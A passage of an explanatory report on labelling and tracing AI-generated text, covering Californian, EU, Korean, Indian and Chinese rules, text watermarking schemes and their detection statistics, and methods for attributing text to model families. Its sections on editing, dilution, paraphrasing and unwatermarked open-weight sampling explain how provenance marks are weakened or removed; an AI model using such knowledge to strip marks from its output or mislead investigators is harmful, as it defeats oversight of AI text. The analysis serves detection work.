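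In the vaccine case, the exclusion of text produces odd results. If the chatbot had also made a photograph of vaccine vials for the article, the photograph would have needed a hidden disclosure, but the 300 words beneath it would not. If the company had asked for the recall notice as a poster with the same sentences, the provider would have had to mark it because a poster is an image. SB 1000's findings list misinformation about public health as a reason for the law, and a false vaccine recall is a clear example.

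### Platforms in California from January 2027

A second law of 30 September 2026, AB 2713, revises the duties that large platforms will have from 1 January 2027 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, 2026). These duties apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million unique monthly users. A platform must detect provenance data, meaning information about where content came from and how it has changed. It must show users whether the data identifies the content as AI-generated and, if so, which system made it. It may not knowingly strip this data if keeping it is technically feasible.

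These duties refer to "content" in general, so they could apply to an uploaded text document that contains provenance data. But the Act does not require providers to put such data in text documents. The platform can also ignore data that does not follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, so it could probably ignore a watermark that only one provider's detector can read.

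The Governor of California's announcement of the signings, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the package as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". AB 2713 is narrower than that, because it binds large platforms, not their users, and protects only standardised data. If someone pasted the vaccine article into a post in January 2027, the platform would have nothing to detect, show or preserve. The announcement also includes a separate measure requiring public comments at local government meetings to come from real people, not AI bots, which suggests that California is willing to regulate AI-written text in particular settings.

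### Federal pressure on California's law

Federal action has not changed California's law so far. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on 29 November that none of these is a statute. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) said that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, and that transparency requirements were likely to be among the targets.

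Political pressure can weaken an AI law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had decided xAI's and the Justice Department's suits over the act.

The bill to watch in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Marking an image as AI-generated does not clearly fall under any of these, though a court might read "risk transparency" broadly. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November that state laws more protective than the federal one should remain in force. None of this affects the vaccine article yet, because California has no rule on such text that Congress could override.

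### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). *South Korea Passes ‘World’s First’ Law to Label AI-Generated Content* (Shein, 2026) includes text among the outputs the Act covers. The "world's first" in the headline is overstated, since China's Measures had already been in force for more than four months.

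Under Article 31(2), a business that provides generative AI, or a product that uses it, must label the output as AI-generated. Shin & Kim, a law firm, explain that the label can be perceptible to people or readable by machines. A provider that chooses a machine-readable label must also give a notice, such as a text or voice message. Because the label only has to show that the output is AI-generated, it does not have to name the provider.

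According to Shin & Kim, the Act does not regulate those who merely receive AI products or services. The company that published the vaccine article would probably count as such a user, so it would not have to label the article, even if no editor was involved. The person who pasted it would have no duty either. A platform that only carried the post would presumably also fall outside the labelling rule, unless it offered its own generative AI.

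That leaves the chatbot's provider. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking* reports that the ministry allows more flexible labelling while content stays inside a service than when someone takes it out. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot's answer, because an employee can read it inside the service and copy it elsewhere a second later. If copying counts as taking content out, a notice on the chatbot's screen might not be enough.

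India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. AI tools must add a prominent label to synthetic content and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata or a similar mark with an identifier for the tool that made it. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and check the answers. The amendment defines synthetic content as audio, visual or audio-visual material that appears real, so it does not cover the vaccine article as plain text. The California rules that come closest to naming a source also exclude text.

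### What happens to the source's name after copying

Of the five jurisdictions, only China requires the hidden mark on a text to name the company behind it, so its rules are the best test of whether such a requirement helps once people copy the text. For the vaccine article, whether it helps depends on how someone took the text out of the chatbot.

Suppose first that the employee copied the answer from the chat window and pasted it into the website's editor. The provider's name was probably never attached to the text, because the Measures place it in a file's metadata and the provider had not yet supplied a file. A platform that checked the text later would not find the name, even though the provider had complied fully.

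If the employee instead exported the answer as a document and copied the words from there, the document would contain the provider's name and the content number, but the web page would not. The requirement would still have some value if the document remained on the company's computer, because an authority that already suspected the company and could inspect its files might find it. This would not help a reader or platform that had only the article.

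The rule works as intended if someone uploads the document itself. The platform reads the metadata, tells readers that the content is AI-generated and adds its own name and number. This could help with reports, essays and other texts shared as files, but a news story or social media post usually reaches readers as plain text without metadata.

A visible label inside the text is more likely than metadata to survive copying. The words "AI generated" at the end of the article are ordinary characters, so they can pass with the rest of the text from the chat window to the website and from there to the post. However, anyone can delete the label in a second, and it does not identify the provider, so it contains less information about the source than the metadata that copying removes.

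Other media have the same problem. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, a common format for recording the origin of media, and notes that people can remove its metadata from a file. The standard's more durable version adds an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a compact description of the content that software can look up. Either one lets someone recover the stored record. For plain text, the equivalents would be a watermark in the wording or a search of the provider's stored outputs. China encourages watermarks and requires logs only when a provider supplies text without a visible label on request, while California requires neither watermarks nor logs. The EU's Code requires a watermark in the vaccine article only if the provider has signed the Code.

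## Checking a text for a provider's watermark

Suppose the chatbot's provider did watermark its output, and an investigator has the 400 tokens of the vaccine article, copied from the social media post. Anyone who holds the provider's secret key can test those words without the original file, the request or the user's account. The test produces a score that depends on the text's length, how much choice the model had in its wording, and how much people have edited the text since.

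### The green-list method

Most detectors of text watermarks adopt or resemble a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, according to *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026). *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) describes what the software does before it writes each token:

1. It combines the last few tokens with a secret key and feeds them into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random.
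2. It uses that number to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The lists change at every step because the preceding tokens change, so no word is always green.

In the earlier made-up example, the model had written "The agency has recalled two" and gave "batches" a probability of 0.55, "lots" 0.30 and "shipments" 0.05. Suppose that "batches" is red, "lots" and "shipments" are green, and the remaining 0.10 is split equally between the two lists. The green tokens have a total probability of 0.40. With δ = 1, the software multiplies each green probability by about 2.72, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. "Lots" rises to 0.48 and "batches" falls to 0.33, though a reader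 would find either word normal. The total probability of a green token rises from 0.40 to 0.64.

To read the watermark, a detector splits the text into tokens, uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position, and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model. A person who has never seen the key has no reason to favour green tokens, so if the green list holds half the vocabulary, about half of that person's tokens should be green. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives the standard score:

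z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

In this formula, g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens in the text, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the number of green tokens above what would be expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For the vaccine article with γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens would be 200, with a standard deviation of 10.

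| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance that unwatermarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article, 400 tokens | 240 | 4.0 | About 3 in 100,000 |
| The article after editing, 400 tokens | 220 | 2.0 | About 2 in 100 |
| An unedited excerpt, 100 tokens | 60 | 2.0 | About 2 in 100 |

The excerpt has the same share of green tokens as the whole article, 60%, but half the score, because z grows with the square root of the length. The excerpt would need 70 green tokens out of 100 to reach 4.0. If the provider accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.33, so the detector would flag the whole article but miss the edited version and the excerpt.

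The last column gives the chance of such a score if the article has no watermark. It does not give the chance that the article has a watermark, which also depends on how common watermarked texts are among those tested. The figures come from the bell curve, which approximates the count of green tokens well when a text is long, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains. For 60 green tokens out of 100, an exact calculation gives a chance of nearly 3 in 100.

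The formula also assumes that the tokens are independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Repetition breaks this assumption. A recall notice may contain the agency's full name five times, and the same token after the same preceding tokens always has the same colour, so the detector counts the same result more than once. In the extreme case where every token and its context occurred exactly twice, the standard deviation for 400 tokens would be 14 instead of 10. The 240 green tokens would then give a z of only 2.8. About 2 in 1,000 unwatermarked texts would score at least that high.

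This problem affects real detectors. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test produced more false positives than the theory predicts. A detector can avoid much of the problem by counting each combination of token and context only once. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) do this for a different watermark, which they developed at Meta. When they ran their detector on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, the false positive rate never exceeded the rate they had set.

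### SynthID-Text and tournament sampling

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which can lower the quality of the text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by changing only the source of randomness. Each token still has the probability the model gave it, when averaged over possible keys.

The method chooses each token through a small tournament, which *MirrorMark* (2026) describes step by step. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, for instance eight for a three-round tournament. The same token can be drawn more than once, so "batches" might fill four of the eight places and "lots" two. The software then pairs the candidates at random. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine a value for each candidate, and the one with the higher value wins its match. The winners meet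 in the next round, with new values, until one token remains. Likely tokens still usually win because they fill more places, but the winners tend to have high values. A detector with the key can recompute those values and average them.

A tournament with one round and two candidates shows why predictable text carries less signal. Suppose each token's value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let C be the probability that both candidates are the same token. If they are the same, there is nothing to choose between and the winner has the value 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has the value 1 unless both values are 0, which makes three quarters. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the combined probability:

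P(value is 1) = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

After "The agency has recalled two", C is about 0.40, so the probability is 0.65, compared with 0.50 in unwatermarked text. When only one continuation is plausible, C is close to 1 and the signal almost disappears. A recall notice full of official names and set phrases therefore probably carries less signal than a travel essay of the same length. Its invented batch numbers may be an exception, because almost any digits would be plausible.

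Each further round adds less evidence than the one before, because the surviving candidates are less varied. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that SynthID-Text can therefore give later rounds less weight in the score. Some of the paper's tests use 30 rounds. Actually running a 30-round tournament would require more than a billion candidates for every token, so practical software calculates each round's effect on the probabilities instead.

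Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot. It compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for watermarked and ordinary answers and found no statistically significant difference. This is strong evidence that the watermark does not bother users, but the test did not measure how often a detector finds the mark in text that people have since cut or rewritten. The same research found that editing and paraphrasing weaken detection.

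### Newer watermarks from Meta and OpenAI

Meta's TextSeal builds on Gumbel-max sampling, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every possible next token a number R between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token, so it picks an unlikely token only if its R is very close to 1. The signal is strong, but the same request always produces the same answer, and the model can get stuck repeating itself. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

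Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal is easier to detect than SynthID-Text at the same level of variety. They used the simpler of SynthID-Text's two detectors because the other has no controlled false positive rate, so the comparison may understate how well Google can detect its watermark. Short answers were difficult for TextSeal too. In a test on 6,000 questions in five languages, with answers averaging about 150 tokens, it detected 63.3% of the watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

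OpenAI announced its watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it combines the randomness of the green-list method with the undistorted probabilities of Gumbel-max, and a fixed budget controls how much randomness it gives up for the sake of the signal. This reduces repetition but makes the watermark harder to detect. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figures for that comparison.

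Two companies have each reported that their own method does at least as well as Google's, but authorities have no common benchmark for checking these claims. New methods are also appearing quickly. *TextSeal2* (2026) came out in the same month as textGrain. In a study published in May, the European Commission (2026) judged existing techniques for marking text only promising, although the law was about to rely on them.

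### What the Code requires of marks and detectors

Providers that sign the Code must mark images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, meaning plain characters with no file around them, needs only a watermark. Signatories must apply it to texts longer than 200 tokens, even though the Code accepts that it may be less reliable there than in very long texts.

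A watermark also needs a detector, which signatories must offer free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Bontcheva and colleagues normally expect the public to have access to a detector if they may see the content, but make an exception for watermarks in free-form text because a weak result could mislead people. Providers can restrict these detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations. The restriction may last only until more reliable methods become established.

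The reader who could not find the recall is not on any of these lists and would have to persuade someone who is to check the article. This restriction seems reasonable while detectors make so many errors, but it means readers depend on a newspaper or fact-checker finding the article interesting enough.

Whoever runs the check can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, which must include a hash of the submitted text, an identifier for the detector and the time. Changing even a comma in the text would produce a different hash, so a fact-checker can prove months later which version of the text the detector examined. Where technically feasible, the result must also show whether it rests on a watermark, metadata or another technique.

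Providers may replace a detector, but the new one must also find the old marks. A provider that developed its own detector and closes down without a replacement must hand the detector to the authorities.

The Code requires tests before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards. Signatories have to measure error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, including texts that their own system did not produce. They must also test whether the mark remains after ordinary changes such as:

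- swapping words for others
- inserting or deleting characters
- cropping
- paraphrasing
- translating a text into another language and back

The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. Signatories use internal benchmarks until recognised ones emerge, and the duty extends only as far as is technically feasible. A provider whose watermark usually disappears after paraphrasing may therefore comply if it has measured this honestly and nobody else does much better. When a particular text is disputed, the test report may be more useful than knowing that the provider complies, because the report should show how often the detector misses texts of that length and kind.

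### How a positive result identifies the company

A fact-checker who wants to test the vaccine article currently has to check for each company's watermark separately, because each watermark needs its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude's key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. The key cannot show that a person or another company's model wrote it. OpenAI's detector likewise reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

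Only Anthropic's key produces a high score on text with its watermark, so a positive result points to Anthropic even though the law does not require the mark to name a company. The watermark does not name the user, and Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or the key could identify a person, organisation or conversation.

That company may still not be the provider. Claude's watermark comes from the model, so it also appears in text from products that other firms build on Claude. If a small firm sold the tool used to write the vaccine article, the investigator would need another way to trace the article from Anthropic to that firm, and then to the website.

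A positive result also does not show that the model composed the text. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Claude's translations also have a watermark because Claude chooses every word, although the law does not require one. The detector could therefore return as strong a result for a human's text that Claude translated as for a story Claude invented.

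Trying many detectors also raises the risk of a false match. If ten companies each run a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unwatermarked text is almost 10%. Delbianco and colleagues recommend choosing a correction for multiple testing in advance. A fact-checker who reports the one positive result should also report the nine negative ones.

The Code is supposed to make the search easier. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way for detectors to work together:

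- a standard access method that sends a query to the relevant detectors
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
- some other solution that works comparably well

With a public signpost, any reader could learn which company's detector to try, which would more or less reveal the company. A shared detector could report that one of its members' systems produced the text without showing which one, and the Code does not clearly forbid that. That would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the text is AI-generated, but it would be less useful to an authority that wants to find the provider.

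### What editing does to a watermark

Changing one word affects more than that word's own contribution to the score. If the green list at each position depends on the four preceding tokens, a new token also scrambles the lists for the four tokens after it. Delbianco and colleagues work out what remains when an editor who does not know the key replaces tokens at random. If δ now stands for the share of tokens replaced and h for the number of preceding tokens that the watermark uses, the surviving share of the signal is

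(1 − δ)^(h+1)

With h = 4, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the signal, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. The vaccine article originally had an excess of 40 green tokens. Replacing about one token in eight would halve that excess to 20, which gives the 220 green tokens and the z of 2.0 in the table above. Replacing a quarter would lower z to about 1, a score that roughly one in six unwatermarked texts would reach.

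The position of the changes matters too. If an editor rewrote a single block of 50 tokens, again one in eight, the change would disturb only 54 positions, and z would still be about 3.5. Swapping a word in every sentence therefore weakens detection much more than replacing the opening paragraph.

OpenAI's measurements of textGrain follow a similar pattern, although the method is different. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of unedited 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that make its product look weak, since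 they are much more useful to an investigator than a general assurance that the watermark is robust.

Delbianco and colleagues also simulated a detector that can return an inconclusive result. They set it to keep false attributions to at most 1% and to miss at most 10% of marked texts outright. For texts of 400 tokens with fairly free wording, about 2% of results were inconclusive when the text was unedited, and just over half were inconclusive when 15% of the tokens had been replaced. At 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's duty begins, the detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked texts when 10% of the tokens had been replaced.

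The simulation used invented probabilities, a one-round tournament, and no edits except random replacement, so real rates will differ. But it shows that a text long enough to need a watermark may be too short for anyone to prove the watermark is there after light editing.

A detector can also give a confident wrong answer if the provider calibrated it on a different kind of text from the one being checked. In the same simulation, a detector was calibrated on clean output and then applied to text with 15% of its tokens replaced. It missed between 80% and nearly 100% of the watermarked texts, although the intended rate was 10%. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) warns that a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary English may not give 1% on paraphrased, German or French text. An authority should therefore ask which texts the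 provider used to set the threshold before it relies on the detector's result.

Mixing machine text with human text dilutes the signal without changing any of the marked words. Sander and colleagues put a 400-token watermarked passage into increasingly long unmarked documents. Once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, a test of the whole text no longer reached the 1% significance level. A detector that searched for marked stretches still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens. It did worse when they split the passage into five scattered pieces of 80 tokens, because each was too short to stand out.

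A person determined to remove a watermark can probably do so. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under broad assumptions, some capable attacker can remove any given watermark without reducing the text's quality. Another risk is forgery, in which a text carries a company's watermark but did not come from its system. The Code requires signatories to test for tampering that misrepresents where a text came from.

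Editing is less of a problem for the labelling duty than these figures suggest, because watermarks work best against careless publishers. An editor who checks the facts and rewrites much of a chatbot's draft may well destroy the watermark, but the editor's employer may then be exempt from labelling the article. A company that pastes in the chatbot's answer without reading or labelling it has probably broken the rule, and the watermark is still intact.

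### Models that anyone can download

The watermarks described here are added by the sampling software, which picks each token after the model has calculated the probabilities. They are not in the model's weights, the trained numbers that a developer releases when it publishes an open model. Anyone who downloads the weights can therefore run the model with sampling software that adds no watermark.

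In tests, Sander and colleagues added Meta's watermark to text from Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and from an open model by OpenAI, without needing either developer's agreement. Detecting the watermark would require the Meta researchers' key, and the result would identify whoever ran the model, not the company that trained it.

Some researchers have tried to train the watermark into the model's weights so that it appears with any sampling software. This could mark text from users who never think about watermarks, but anyone who has the weights can also change them to try to remove the watermark.

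The Code can do little about it. It only encourages model developers to build in watermarking. Signatories must normally prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but for open-source systems they need only mention this as good practice in the documentation.

If the owner of the news-like website ran an open model on its own computers, the duty to mark the articles would probably fall on the owner. The owner could do this with free tools. Google has released software for SynthID-Text, Meta has published TextSeal's code, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain. But an owner who wanted readers to believe a false report of a recall would have no reason to use them. Even if an honest owner watermarked the articles, a fact-checker would have trouble checking for the watermark because they would not know that this small website had a detector.

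According to *PostMark* (2024), most watermarking methods need access to the model's internal scores, so only the company running the model can apply them. This is a problem for small firms that rent a model over the internet. PostMark's own method works on finished text. It selects words that suit the text's meaning and has a second model rewrite the text to include them, so a firm can add a watermark without the developer's help.

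### Which providers watermark text in December 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all introduced or announced text watermarks, but their coverage differs.

| Company | Method | Where the text carries a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output from 19 listed Claude models, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, with a rollout announced in October; elsewhere only for developers who switch it on |
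| Meta | TextSeal | Published as research, with no announced use in its products |

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) dates Google's use of SynthID-Text to 2024, two years before the EU duty applied. Anthropic began watermarking text from its new models in August 2026 and has since extended the watermark to older models. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as watermarked, including when they are used through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Users cannot switch the watermark off, and Anthropic applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

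Anthropic's detector is open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and similar organisations, as well as some business customers, but not to the public.

OpenAI's approach is narrower. On 5 October, it said it would add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. The legal deadline for products already on the market in August passed on 2 December. Developers can turn the watermark on for some of OpenAI's models, but it is off by default. A company that sells a writing tool in the EU and never changes this setting could therefore supply unmarked text while assuming that OpenAI marks it. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case.

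Other companies have been less clear than Anthropic about whether they watermark text from their own models. In August, a round-up by InfoQ (2026) mentioned only image marking for Meta's products. Microsoft, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers may watermark their models' text.

If the employee wrote the vaccine article with Claude on 3 December and the company published it unchanged, a fact-checker with access to Anthropic's detector would have a fair chance of finding the watermark. The fact-checker would find no watermark if the employee had used a downloaded model or a writing tool whose maker had left OpenAI's watermark off. Negative results from Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's detectors would be consistent with either of those cases, with a heavily edited chatbot answer, or with an article that a person wrote without AI.

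## Inferring the model from the text alone

Even if no detector finds a watermark in the vaccine article, an investigator can compare its wording with text from known models. Models differ in how often they use particular words, and software can learn these differences from samples. The result is a best guess, usually among the models the investigator thought to include.

### Classifiers, likelihoods and tests on many samples

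The most direct approach is to train a classifier. Researchers collect thousands of texts from each model, label them by source and train software to predict the label. Classifiers do very well on texts that resemble their training data, but they can pick up habits that a model shows only in one kind of writing, such as a stock phrase in its news stories. La Cava and Tagarelli's *OpenTuringBench* (2025), which uses text from small open models, shows how much this matters. The best of 11 detectors had an F1 score of only 0.51 on texts from an unfamiliar domain. (F1 combines how many of a model's texts a method finds with how many of its attributions are right, and 1 is perfect.)

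Another approach is to compare likelihoods. An investigator would calculate how probable the article's 400 tokens are under each candidate model and suspect the one that gives the highest probability. Pang and colleagues define attribution without marks in essentially this way. But the investigator doesn't know the request that produced the article, and commercial providers don't always disclose their models' probabilities. Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *kNNProxy* that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 no longer returns the probabilities that one earlier method relied on.

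Researchers therefore build a stand-in for each candidate model. For kNNProxy, they store many passages from a model and the token that followed each one. At every position in the disputed text, the software finds the most similar stored passages and blends the tokens that followed them with the predictions of a small open model. It repeats this for each candidate and picks the one whose stand-in gives the text the highest probability.

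kNNProxy was right 84% of the time on average among four older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM-2, Claude Instant and Llama-2. Guessing would give 25%. It recognised 94% of Llama-2's texts and 88% of PaLM-2's, which leaves an average of about 77% for the other two. The stored passages came from the same benchmark as the test texts, so the result says little about unfamiliar writing.

The third approach needs many samples from one source. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, built a tool called Anubis that takes a set of code samples and decides whether most of them came from a suspect model:

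1. It estimates how probable each sample is under the suspect model and sorts the samples into buckets by probability.
2. It draws new samples from the suspect model and sorts them in the same way.
3. It compares how the two sets are spread across the buckets.
4. It compares how often particular samples occur within each bucket.

Anubis accepts the suspect only if both comparisons show a close enough match. With about 2,000 samples, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 when the sets it had to tell apart differed enough, for instance when at most 20% of one set and at least 90% of the other came from the suspect. AUROC is the chance that a test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

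Anubis was tested on small code models with one to three billion parameters, and all the samples in a set answered the same programming problem. A website that publishes 300 articles a day would produce 2,000 in a week, but they would cover many different subjects. Anubis also needs the suspect model's probabilities. It can't identify which model wrote a single article, but pooling evidence across articles could help an authority investigating a whole website.

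### How ATLAS compares model families

Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, compares how likely a text is under different model families. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and leaves those parameters unchanged. For each family, the researchers add a small set of trainable numbers and adjust them until the model predicts that family's text well. With five families, the additions amount to 0.33% of the model's parameters.

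ATLAS has a separate version for each model family, such as GPT or Claude, and each version learns only to predict text from its own family. None is trained to tell families apart. Ko and colleagues expected this to make the method less dependent on superficial cues than a classifier is.

To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through every adapted version and scores each family k at each token t:

r(k, t) = the product, over every other family j, of min(pₖ / pⱼ, 1)^(1/T)

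Here pₖ is the probability that family k's version gives to the token that appears. The "min" does the clipping, so a family loses points when a rival predicted the token better but gains none for beating a rival. T controls how heavily the method penalises a difference.

Suppose three families' versions give "lots" probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 after "The agency has recalled two". With T = 1, the first family scores 1 because no rival gave the word a higher probability. The second scores 0.5 because it gave the word half the first family's probability. The third gave it a quarter of the first family's probability and half of the second's, so it scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. ATLAS averages these scores over all tokens and over T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, then picks the family with the highest average.

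Clipping stops one strange token from deciding the result. In a comparison between only two families, A and B, A's version might give each of 399 of the article's tokens a probability 1% higher than B's does, while B's gives one odd batch number a probability 1,000 times higher. If ATLAS just added up the logarithms of the probabilities, B would win, because the batch number would count 6.9 in B's favour and the other tokens only 4.0 in A's. With clipping and T = 1, the batch number lowers A's score by at most one point, while the other tokens lower B's by about four, so A wins.

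This matters most for new models. In a comparison with 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised accuracy on unfamiliar versions from 78.24% to 82.79%. When the domain was also unfamiliar, it raised accuracy from 66.95% to 72.07%.

### Accuracy on new subjects and new versions

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on their own benchmark, MAABench, which has 228,520 machine-written texts from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They based their requests on details of human-written texts, such as news headlines, and gave every model the same requests. The models had to write 90 to 220 words of continuous prose and invent any names and figures they needed.

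The benchmark covers six domains and four versions of each model family. The researchers trained ATLAS on news, encyclopedia articles, academic abstracts and product reviews, all from the oldest version of each family. They held back patent abstracts and forum questions to test it on new domains, and three later releases per family to test it on new versions. For GPT, they trained it on GPT-5 and tested it on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

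| Test texts | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and versions | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| New domains | 97.97% | 95.31% |
| New versions | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| New domains and new versions | 74.27% | 65.27% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy. ATLAS is clearly better than the earlier methods where the task is hard, but its accuracy drops far more with a new model version than with a new domain.

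The vaccine article reads like a news story, so the new-domain problem may not arise. If the model that wrote it is newer than those in the training data, the closest available accuracy figure is 84.30%. Accuracy may be lower for an article from December 2026, because it fell as versions moved further from the training version, and the latest Claude model in the benchmark, Opus 5, is older than Claude Fable 5.2. All the Claude models in MAABench are Opus models and all the Gemini models are Flash models, so the benchmark doesn't show how well ATLAS would recognise other lines within those families.

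The errors are also skewed towards Claude. When both domain and version were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, while correctly identifying more than 92% of Claude's. The overall accuracy therefore doesn't tell an investigator how likely an answer of "Claude" is to be right. That probability has to be calculated separately.

Retraining could presumably recover much of the accuracy lost to new versions. With only 1,000 training texts per family, ATLAS reached 98.65% on familiar domains and versions, so a laboratory that collected 1,000 texts from each new release might keep up fairly well. It would also have to keep samples from old versions, because a suspicious article may be months old.

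Other conditions in MAABench are also more uniform than in real use. Every model generated text at the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, and with reasoning switched off or at its lowest level. Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on OpenTuringBench, where its accuracy fell from 99.80% to 89.71% when the test texts were generated at a higher temperature than the training texts.

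### When the source is not on the list

Every test text in MAABench comes from one of the five families, and ATLAS has to assign each text to one of them. The article an investigator is examining may come from a model that wasn't included, or from a person. If a person wrote the vaccine article, the five-family version would still attribute it to one of the five families.

An investigator can reduce that risk by first testing whether a machine wrote the text. ATLAS also does this well, catching 97.25% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1% on MAABench texts from new domains and new versions. But that result doesn't help when a model outside the list wrote the text.

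In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the open-list problem. They had ten recent models write 325 books, averaging about 49,000 words. They then removed one model at a time from the training data and tested attribution methods on that model's books. The correct answer was that none of the listed models had written them, which a method could give by rejecting a text when its confidence was below a threshold.

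Methods that seemed almost perfect at choosing from a closed list of models did much worse when the text came from a model not on the list. A classifier that counts short sequences in the text had an F1 score of 0.96 for listed models and 0.28 for unlisted ones. Shetty and colleagues' own method, TRACE, uses a small language model to compare how predictable successive tokens are. The variant that did best on unlisted models scored 0.58 on them and 0.91 on listed ones. Results varied a lot between runs, but even the best method was unreliable when given entire books.

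*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) presents a test of whether a text came from a particular model or an unknown source, and proves that both false matches and missed matches become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer. However, the guarantee holds only if the unknown source is distinguishable from the particular model, and many current models write alike.

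### Distilled models and the wrong provider

One reason models write alike is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. The student can pick up the teacher's style along with its skills. The two models may have different developers and providers, and the teacher's provider may know nothing about the student.

Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini. It could reject a text if none of its three adapted Qwen models predicted the text better than the original Qwen model did. The researchers tested it on about 2,000 texts from each of six student models with known teachers, and also on models whose developers have reported no such teacher.

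| Source of the texts | Reported teacher | Family named most often | Share of texts | Texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student built on Qwen3.5-27B | Claude | Claude | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Student built on Llama-3.1-8B | GPT | GPT | 87.3% | 30.2% |
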